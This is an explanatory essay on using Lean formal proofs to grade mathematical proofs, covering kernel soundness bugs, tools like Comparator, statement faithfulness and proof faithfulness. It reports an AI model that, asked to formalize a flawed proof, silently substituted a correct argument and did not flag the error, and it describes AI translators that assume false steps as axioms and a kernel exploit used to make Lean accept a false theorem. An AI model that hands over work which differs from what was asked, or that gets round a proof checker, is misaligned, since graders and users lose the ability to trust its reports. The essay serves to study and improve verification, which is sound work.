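The odds that a proof is correct start at 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Acceptance by the weaker translator multiplies them by 80/15, to 8 to 1. Acceptance by the stronger one multiplies them by 98/60, to about 2.5 to 1. Once a translator passes 80% of correct proofs, passing more of them can raise the odds by at most a quarter, while passing four times as many wrong proofs divides the odds by four. A prover that could prove all 1,000 theorems on its own would leave the odds unchanged, so its acceptances would carry no information about the written proofs.

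A rejection, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the stronger translator, because a proof that translator rejects has only a 7% chance of being correct. Adding false theorems to the batch would make rejections by either translator more informative, since neither could prove a false theorem, but it would not change the share of accepted proofs that are correct.

A stronger prover can therefore make a system better at checking theorems but worse at grading proofs. ProofFlow's dependency graph and LeanSide's fixed lemma statements can help prevent this by limiting how far the prover can depart from the written proof. If such a restriction kept the pass rate for wrong proofs at 15% while a better prover raised the rate for correct ones to 98%, then 588 of 648 accepted proofs, or 91%, would be correct.

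### Does the file compile?

The example assumed that the check was sound, but a grader has to establish this. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by AI. He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. He asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel.

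One of Buzzard's four questions, whether the Lean statement matches the paper's, is about statement faithfulness. He found that the code for around 38 of the OpenAI papers did not even state the main theorem. His other three questions together cover the soundness of the check. None of the four is about whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument, because he was explaining when to believe a theorem.

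To find out whether a proof compiles, someone has to build the whole project, including every file the theorem depends on. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, which it did after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On his own machine, he had used a sandbox, which isolates code from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

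A grader can also reject a correct proof just because it runs the file under a different release of Lean from the translator's. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by a language model used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Two of them no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, although the mathematics was unchanged, because newer releases had changed how Lean handled certain steps.

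### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

A file can compile without proving its theorem. Besides leaving a `sorry` somewhere, a translator that can't prove a step can simply assume it. For the flawed proof about odd numbers, it might write:

```lean
axiom key_step (k : ℤ) : 4 ∣ k * (k + 1)
```

If a translation declares a false step as an axiom named `key_step`, the rest of the proof can still compile. Since the axiom is false, Lean could also derive any other statement from it. The command `#print axioms` reveals the problem by listing `key_step`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to check that the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. If a proof is unfinished, the list also includes `sorryAx`.

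The axiom list also reveals native evaluation, in which Lean runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result. This is fast, but it makes the proof depend on the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the original string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equalled a non-empty one, and it could use that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug, and the axiom list would have shown that the proof relied on native evaluation.

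A clean axiom list doesn't show that the theorem is still the one the grader asked for. The translator may have changed a definition while trying to get the file to compile, and hostile code can change how Lean interprets a statement. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, guards against both by checking the submission against a fixed target. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, the tool works as follows:

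1. The grader writes a challenge file that states the theorem, usually with `sorry` for the proof. The translator submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof.
2. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result.
3. It checks that everything used in the statement of the theorem is identical in the two files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the grader has permitted.
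5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again.

Comparator would reject a solution file that changed `2 * k` to `3 * k` in the definition of an even number, even if the theorem looked the same.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge file is right. If the translator wrote that file too, the tool guarantees only that the statement didn't change afterwards. Problems that ask for an answer need extra care, because the solution file has to supply a definition that the challenge leaves open. The Comparator page gives the example of a challenge to find a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". Someone could submit the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer and prove the equivalence in one line. The developers therefore require a person or another program to inspect such answers.

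Reservoir also lists SafeVerify, which makes a similar comparison and allows only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used it to verify some solutions on its leaderboard.

### The kernel bug of summer 2026

All these checks rely on the kernel, and in July 2026 Ramana Kumar showed that it could accept a false theorem. He published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

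de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the problem to the way the kernel handled certain nested definitions of new types. While processing such a definition, the kernel dropped any parameters that the definition listed but never used, so it never checked what a user had put there. An ill-formed expression in one of those places could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every other theorem follows. The bug was a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because another part of Lean checks the same expressions first. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, which is code that builds Lean definitions and can send them directly to the kernel.

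Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. The post-mortem, published on August 1, lists no genuine result that relied on the bug. Anyone who doubts an older result can recheck its files with the corrected kernel.

The Collatz exploit worked even through Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix. Six days before that fix, the developers had fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use that bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. The Collatz exploit was in the exported proof itself, so stopping it required a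 kernel without the bug.

### Checking with more than one kernel

Several people have written independent kernels for Lean. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Comparator can run it alongside the official kernel. It did not have the bug that Kumar exploited, but it accepted his file because the version he used, which was a week old, had an unrelated bug that the file also exploited. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug by the time anyone reported the one in the official kernel. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the exploit needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date.

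Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, partly answers this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, people had gone looking for these bugs, and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them. Lean's release notes also describe a bug that made both the official kernel and nanoda accept the same bogus proof.

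A more thorough remedy is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and that the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction as long as a standard form of set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche misbehave, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, which has a different compiler. The Rust version, con-ron, is another of the four.

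Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean's many kernels, runs each of them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In the round under way in late 2026, the official kernel judged every proof correctly. Con-leche accepted none of the invalid proofs, though it declined to process three of them. The tests include the exploit behind the Collatz file, so a good score shows that a kernel resists known attacks, but new ones could still succeed.

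Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. That makes kernel bugs a smaller worry for a grader than translators that repair proofs as part of their normal work. Extra kernels also take little compute to run on proofs of normal size. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. The largest AI-written projects are harder to check. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to that size.

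## Whether the formal statement matches the theorem claimed

A sound check can't establish that the statement in the Lean file is the theorem the writer meant to prove, because the informal theorem is not in the file. A grader therefore has to compare the two statements in a separate step, including every definition the formal one uses.

### Small slips with large effects

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In his Xena Project post, Buzzard gave a Lean version with a mistake in it. Slightly adapted, it reads:

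```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ holds when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true. Only a proof of it would fail to compile. A grader using this version would therefore reject even a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If it also searched for refutations, it would immediately find one and report that the theorem was false.

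A slip can also make a theorem too weak. Suppose that a translator tries to exclude 0 by requiring the product abc to be positive, but gets the inequality backwards:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (h : a * b * c < 0) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so no values of a, b and c satisfy the condition `h`. The theorem is vacuous because it covers no cases, and the one-line proof is valid. This statement passes the kernel and the axiom check without warning, whereas one that is too strong causes a failure that someone may investigate.

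Lean's default values can hide a different kind of error. Mathematicians often define something as the least number with a certain property, which makes sense only if some number has the property. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which none does. In simplified form, let m be the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(m + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But every natural number n is the sum of n and 0, so m does not exist and r is undefined. Here is a translation that Lean accepts:

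```lean
noncomputable def m : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (m + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

For a set of natural numbers, `sInf` gives the least element, or 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so in the Lean file m is 0 and r is 1. The statement Lean proved is true, since the identity holds for every rational number. But the prose was about a number that does not exist, and a grader should have objected.

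Default values are normal in Lean, where functions must return something for every input. Dividing by zero, for example, gives 0. These defaults do no harm as long as someone proves separately that the intended object exists. A careful translator can force this by using Mathlib's `Nat.find`, which returns the least natural number with a given property but requires a proof that there is one. The translator would then get stuck on the existence proof that the writer had overlooked.

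### Errors in the definitions

Anyone who knows some Lean can check a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, because it uses only arithmetic. Other famous statements look just as short but depend on long chains of definitions. One example is the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about the geometry of shapes given by polynomial equations. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of it, proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of open problems, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib because the contributors had to add concepts that Mathlib still lacks.

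Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as a few infinite families plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification, stated using an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library. A reader can skip most of these because they contain proofs, which the kernel checks. But about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of all the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

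He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for some errors. If a typo had replaced one of the sporadic groups with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But this reasoning does not cover mistakes that make the theorem easier. If the statement says only that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition loose enough to add extra groups to the list would leave the statement true and provable.

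An error in a definition also affects later theorems that use it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated a logic textbook into Lean. One of the book's proof rules allows the step from "x has this property" to "everything has this property" under two conditions, one of which is that the argument has not assumed anything special about x. The first Lean version of the rule left out both conditions, and Lean accepted it. With that rule, someone who had assumed that x was even could conclude that every number was even. Lean's own logic remained sound, but the file did not describe the textbook's logic, so any later theorem about that logic would have been about the wrong system.

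People miss such errors too. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a linear algebra theorem about vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, a convention the textbook explains in an earlier passage and not in the theorem. ProofNet, a benchmark with expert-curated Lean statements, covered only the complex numbers until a different group of experts corrected it.

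### Lean code that proves something else

The simplest mismatch occurs when the Lean code omits the paper's main theorem, as with around 38 of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, so this is about 13%. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main result in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but which is not the full conjecture.

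OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without saying that it proved every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished on the release date. A grader that checked only that a Lean file compiled would still have passed these papers.

Meta's announcement *AutoformBot* (May 2026) presented a "verified library" of over 45,000 Lean declarations, which thousands of AI agents had translated from 26 textbooks. But the accompanying paper, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the agents formalized only 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71.3%, and did not complete any of the books. The success rate ranged from 40.0% for a course on Lie groups to 98.9% for one on real analysis.

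These figures depend on how Meta defined success. The project first had to compile without suspicious code. One agent then matched each statement in the book with a Lean declaration, and three model judges scored the match from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for the integrity of the proof, and one for the quality of the code. A statement passed if each judge gave it at least 3. It could pass even if its proof relied on another of the book's lemmas that still contained `sorry`. Only the lemma counted as a failure, although `#print axioms` would have flagged both.

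Lean users who read the library found serious faults, and Bastounis and colleagues quote three of these users from an online discussion. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported a 56% success rate, and wrote that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized". The only book with that rate in Meta's results is *Geometry of Manifolds*, with 40 of 72 statements. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry course and found that the agents had proved only what was already in Mathlib. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in this area.

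Three users' comments can't establish an error rate for all 26 books, but one problem that Meta reported would explain McCarthy's finding. Rammal and colleagues write that agents sometimes replaced a difficult concept, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition, and that this could make many later statements wrong. In a book about manifolds, one such definition could invalidate nearly every statement. Judges who scored statements separately could then have made the same mistake dozens of times.

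Meta's paper acknowledged that readers should not automatically trust model judges. It reported that human experts had inspected one book and agreed with the judges' conclusions. It also described the code as worse than what experts write. Slides for a talk by Rammal, also called *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, list reliance on model judges as a limitation and propose working with Lean experts on faithfulness. They do not address the complaints about particular books.

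### Ways to measure faithfulness

The easiest test to run is whether the formal statement compiles. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks and tested how well language models could translate them. The table shows some of their results for theorems, examples and exercises, for which the models had to write a statement but not a proof.

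| Translator | Compiled | Faithful, among those that compiled | Compiled and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Goedel 32B | 23.2% | 30.6% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, best prompt | 21.7% | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 9.8% |

Of all the translators, Kimina produced statements that compiled most often but were faithful least often, which shows that a compile rate can be badly misleading. The best result was 16.7% for definitions and 2.6% for about 700 items that depended on the longest chains of earlier concepts. All the translators were open models, and most were small, so these results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

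Another method is back-translation, in which a model turns the Lean statement into prose and someone compares the result with the original. This makes the statement accessible to people who can't read Lean. But as Bastounis and colleagues point out, the prose translation could also be unfaithful. Even an accurate translation can hide the error. A model might correctly describe Buzzard's statement as being about "all natural numbers a, b and c", and a mathematician who starts the natural numbers at 1 would see nothing wrong.

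In a stricter test, a prover tries to show that the new formal statement and a trusted one imply each other. ProofBridge's developers used this test, but they had reference translations, which a grader of new theorems usually lacks. Also, any two statements that Lean can prove imply each other, even if they mean different things. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a translator that changes "infinitely many odd numbers" to "infinitely many prime numbers". Both claims are true, so a strong prover could show that each implies the other just by proving both, and the test works only if the prover is too weak to do this.

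Equivalence is a better test for definitions than for theorems, because two equivalent definitions must agree on every object. For example, "multiple of 2" and "multiple of 3" cannot be proved equivalent, because the number 2 satisfies only the first.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a formal statement by its consequences, without a reference translation. A language model reads the informal theorem and suggests probes, which are claims that should or should not follow from it. To target likely errors, a program makes altered copies of the theorem, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and the model looks for probes that distinguish the original from each copy. The system translates the probes into Lean, and a prover has up to 30 seconds to settle whether each one follows from the formal statement. For Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a good probe would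 be 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, which follows from the Lean statement but not from the real theorem.

The result is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how many probes behaved as expected. The system accepts a statement that scores at least 0.93, rejects one below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person. Mohammad and Sheikh tested it on 2,183 pairs of informal and Lean statements, some with known errors and the rest with none. It caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, while compilation caught 41.2% and a model judge caught 63.3%. The system wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful statements.

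If a grader had 1,000 translated statements, 300 of them unfaithful, the probes would catch about 269 of the 300 and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 700. Of the 710 that passed, 31, or about 4%, would still be unfaithful.

The probing method shares the logical weakness of equivalence proofs. Once a prover can prove the formal statement, assuming that statement lets it derive nothing new. A perfect prover could therefore derive every provable probe from any true statement, even one much weaker than the theorem, such as the vacuous version of Fermat. The 30-second limit makes this less likely, but the problem could get worse as provers improve. The method is more reliable when a translation error makes the statement false, because a false statement implies everything, including the probes that should not follow.

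Most systems rely on a model to judge whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Patel and colleagues tested several such models on 200 translated items that people had labelled. CriticLean 32B, which was trained for this task, judged 75% of the theorem statements and 80% of the definitions correctly, compared with 82.6% and 86.4% on two earlier benchmarks of easier mathematics. GPT-5.2, with a prompt designed for the new test, judged 80% of the theorem statements and 86% of the definitions correctly. The researchers used CriticLean for the faithfulness scores in the table above because it was cheaper and open, but its errors make those scores approximate.

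FaithAlign, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, gives judges a harder task. A judge has to link each part of the informal statement to the corresponding part of the Lean code and label each link faithful or unfaithful. The judge also gets the relevant textbook passages and the Lean definitions the statement uses. The benchmark has 460 items with 4,982 links, and 296 of the items contain at least one defect.

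GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding the defects, with an F1 score of 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more. It did especially badly on defects that involved the surrounding context, failing to link 68.6% of them. An accept-or-reject test would give higher scores, because the judge would not have to mark the right passages and could reject a statement after finding only one defect. But a translator that corrects its work from the judge's comments needs the judge to find every defect.

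### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues prove their result about the halting problem with a more general version of the "least number" example. Take a list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, where k is at least 9. An author picks one of them, p, and defines m as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and makes the same trivial claim about (r + 1)² as before. The number m exists exactly when

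∃n ∀x₁ … ∀xₖ p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0.

They hold that a faithful translator must translate this text if m exists and refuse if it does not. They then prove that no algorithm can make this decision correctly for every polynomial on the list. The main steps are:

1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. This comes from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether such equations have solutions.
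2. For that polynomial, m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

The third step is a standard result. With such a device, you could ask whether the program halts on input 0, then on input 1, and so on. If the program ran forever on some input, you would eventually find out, but if it halted on every input, you would never finish asking.

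Bastounis and colleagues make the problem progressively harder by adding layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of m. They measure difficulty by how many nested limits a solution needs. The halting problem needs one. You can guess "never halts" and change your answer if the program stops, so your guesses eventually settle on the truth, though you may never know when they have. The problem about polynomials needs two, and for any larger number there is a version that needs that many. This is what they mean when they write that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

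The mathematics does not depend on how capable the AI system is, but it does depend on the premise that a translator must refuse a text about an object that does not exist. A translator can often express a claim faithfully without knowing whether it is true, as when it keeps the false claim that 4 divides k(k + 1). It could likewise treat "let m be the least such number" as including a claim that such a number exists, and use `Nat.find` to leave that claim for the prover. Translation would then be routine for every polynomial on the list. The hard question would remain, but it would be about what is provable, and provers already fail on some true statements.

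Even if the premise is right, the theorem concerns the worst case, and the texts that a grader receives may be nothing like the worst case. An author who defines a least number usually has a reason to think it exists, and often gives it. The halting problem is unsolvable in the same worst-case sense, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs halt. By default, Lean rejects a recursive function unless it can establish that the function terminates. This excludes some functions that do terminate, so users supply the missing argument or rewrite the function.

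A grader can similarly avoid this limit by abstaining. The result covers a translator that must always produce either a faithful translation or a statement that none is possible, but a grader can also answer "not determined". For texts like the one about m, it could require a proof that the number exists and abstain if it did not find one. It would then never accept a claim about a number that did not exist, though it would sometimes abstain on a good text. Bastounis and colleagues write that a translator must admit that it can't decide many cases.

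Models have difficulty recognizing when they should abstain. Feng and colleagues tested this by removing the textbook context from 146 items. In 85 of these, the remaining text had more than one reasonable reading, and the Lean statement was faithful to some readings but not others. The right label for these was "undecidable", meaning here that the text does not contain enough information, not that no algorithm exists. The linear algebra theorem would be such a case if the text did not say which numbers the vector spaces used. GPT-6 Astra did best, correctly identifying 28.2% of the undecidable items. The models often gave a definite verdict instead.

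## Formal proofs that differ from the written argument

If Lean has soundly checked a formal proof, and the formal statement means exactly what the writer's theorem means, then the theorem is true. Whether the check also shows that the written proof is right depends on proof faithfulness, which is how closely the formal proof follows the written one. In a completely faithful translation, every claim in the text has a counterpart in Lean. Each counterpart follows from the facts the writer relied on, for the reason the writer gave, and the translator adds only details that the intended reader would have supplied. A false step in the text therefore becomes a false step in Lean, which the kernel rejects.

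Most real translations are looser than this. Some of the differences don't matter to a grader, while others should change the grade.

### How a formal proof can depart from the text

Take again the theorem that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd. With n = 2k + 1, we have n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). A Lean proof can differ from a written proof of this theorem in at least four ways:

- It fills in a routine step. The writer notes that k(k + 1) is even because one of any two consecutive integers is even. The Lean proof treats even k and odd k separately and does the arithmetic for each.
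- It takes another route. The writer gives the same correct argument, but the Lean proof never mentions k. It checks that 1, 3, 5 and 7 all have squares that leave remainder 1 on division by 8.
- It fills a gap. The writer goes straight from n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) to the conclusion, and the prover supplies the missing fact that k(k + 1) is even.
- It replaces the argument. The writer claims that k(k + 1) is divisible by 4, which is false, and the Lean proof reaches the theorem without that claim.

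Lean accepts the file in all four cases. The text that claims divisibility by 4 is wrong, and the two texts that give the correct reason are right. The text with the missing fact is harder to grade, because a reader of a research paper would supply the fact without noticing, but in a first-year exercise it may be the only thing the student had to prove. Lean has no information about the intended reader, so it can't distinguish a gap from a routine step.

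A reader may not even be able to tell from the Lean file alone whether the written argument was correct. A translator could produce the same file, containing the proof by remainders, from either the correct argument or the false one, so someone has to go back to the text to find out which it was.

People who formalize proofs by hand also change the argument. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. One part of her proof relies on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize, so the team proved the same claim more directly. Lee says this often happens when the original depends on theorems that are harder to formalize than the main result. The change did no harm because the team was not using Lean to judge Viazovska's proof, which was already published.

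### A wrong proof of a true inequality

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen tested what a current model does with a wrong proof. Their theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for every real x ≥ −1. The written proof runs roughly as follows:

> The polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1. So p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is at least 0 because neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1.

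The theorem is true, but the writer has swapped the roots. The double root is at 1, and the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, for example, p(x) is 1 but the writer's product is −1. The last sentence is also false, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1, so the conclusion would not have followed even if the factorization had been right.

Bastounis and colleagues gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof. A Lean proof with the correct factorization can be very short:

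```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by
    ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line contains the factorization, and `ring` proves it by expanding both sides. The last line uses the facts that a square is nonnegative, that x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1, and that the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative.

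No Lean file can both follow the written argument and compile without `sorry`, because the argument contains a false equation. The model could have reported the problem or left a `sorry` at the false step, but it produced a file that compiled and did not translate the argument faithfully. A grader that checked only whether the file compiled without `sorry` would have passed the written proof. If the grader had required the writer's own factorization, `ring` would have failed, and the grader could have refuted the equation by setting x to 0.

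### Two right proofs of the same fact

The second example from Bastounis and colleagues starts from a correct proof that the trace of A² is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. Such a matrix is a square table of real numbers in which the entry in row i and column j, written aᵢⱼ, always equals aⱼᵢ. The trace is the sum of the entries on the main diagonal.

The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, with its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ on the diagonal. Every real symmetric matrix has such a basis, and changing the basis does not change the trace of A². In the new basis the trace is λ₁² + … + λₙ², a sum of squares.

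The model's Lean proof works directly with the entries of A. By the definition of matrix multiplication, the trace of A² is the sum of aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ over all i and j. Because A is symmetric, each term equals aᵢⱼ², so this is also a sum of squares.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof adds the squares of the eigenvalues, 3 and −1, to get 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof adds the squares of the entries to get 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are correct, and the Lean version is arguably better because it doesn't require eigenvalues.

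The written proof in this example is correct, but a grader can't conclude that from the Lean proof, which leaves the most substantial part of the text unchecked. Suppose the writer had justified the change of basis by claiming that every real matrix has an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors, which is false unless the matrix is symmetric. The same Lean proof would still have compiled, because it never changes the basis.

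### Why a compile-and-repair loop produces these results

A compile-and-repair loop stops as soon as the draft Lean file proves the formal statement. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this test does not involve the written proof. A revision that fixes an error in the written proof, or replaces its argument with a different one, can therefore pass.

If the written proof contains a false step, the loop can end only when the translator changes the argument or gives up. A faithful translation of a correct proof can pass, but the loop stops at the first valid proof the translator reaches, whether or not it follows the written argument. The easiest proof to write in Lean may be very different from the written one. In the trace example, the direct calculation avoids having to set up a diagonal basis.

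Lee recommends formalization to writers who are unsure of their own proofs, because they can see whether the argument breaks at some point. This works when the person formalizing the proof notices the break. An automatic loop may repair the break and return a finished file, so the writer never learns that the original argument broke.

Translating the accepted Lean proof back into prose does not solve the problem either. As Bastounis and colleagues observe, even if the new prose is accurate, someone has to confirm that its reasoning matches the original text. This may be easier than comparing prose with code, but the kernel still can't check it.

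### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The most prominent comparison of a long written proof with its Lean version concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. The company published a Lean proof and a 166-page paper written by AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, producing and checking the Lean version took a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

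The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but press coverage often treated it as a check of the paper as well. The Next Web called it "a formalisation of the argument", and Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's proof. OpenAI describes the code a little more narrowly, as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper.

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) compares the 17 hours with an old estimate of 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Assuming that research is 20 times harder, he calculates 132,800 person-hours for the 166 pages. This calculation assumes that someone would formalize the paper page by page. OpenAI's system could prove the theorem in whatever way was easiest in Lean, so the comparison overstates how much faster it would have been at formalizing the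 paper that way.

Bastounis and colleagues found that the code differs from the paper in at least two places. They argue that the Lean check does not settle whether the paper is correct, and they take no position on that question.

#### Lemma 8.6

The first difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat every time either variable increases by 1. The lemma uses the operator

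N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂,

which measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. Given a smooth function F with average 0, N⁻¹F is the smooth function with average 0 that N turns into F. The lemma bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F by those of F. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are then:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
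- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of five extra derivatives of F, and the paper's bound requires only four.

Both proofs write F as a Fourier series, a sum of waves with one wave for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). The paper's argument, with a few details filled in, goes like this:

1. Applying N⁻¹ divides the coefficient of wave k by a fixed multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be small, but it is never smaller than a constant divided by |k|. To see why, write it as (k₂ − k₁) + √2k₁ and multiply by (k₂ − k₁) − √2k₁. The product is (k₂ − k₁)² − 2k₁², a whole number that is not 0 unless k is. The division therefore costs at most one factor of |k|.
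2. Taking m derivatives costs up to m more factors of |k|.
3. Bounding the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 forces its coefficients to shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
4. This leaves terms of size 1/|k|³. The number of waves with |k| close to r grows in proportion to r, so the whole sum behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

With only three extra derivatives, the last sum would be the sum of 1/r, which is infinite, and this argument would fail. The Lean proof applies a general lemma that uses four factors of |k| to make the sum finite, whereas the paper uses three. Dividing by a small number requires one more factor, so the Lean proof uses five in total.

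These steps prove the paper's bound. The Lean proof takes a different route to a weaker result, which is still sufficient for the formalization. But because the code doesn't prove the paper's bound, a reader has to check that bound by following the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues report that several related lemmas in the code also use five derivatives.

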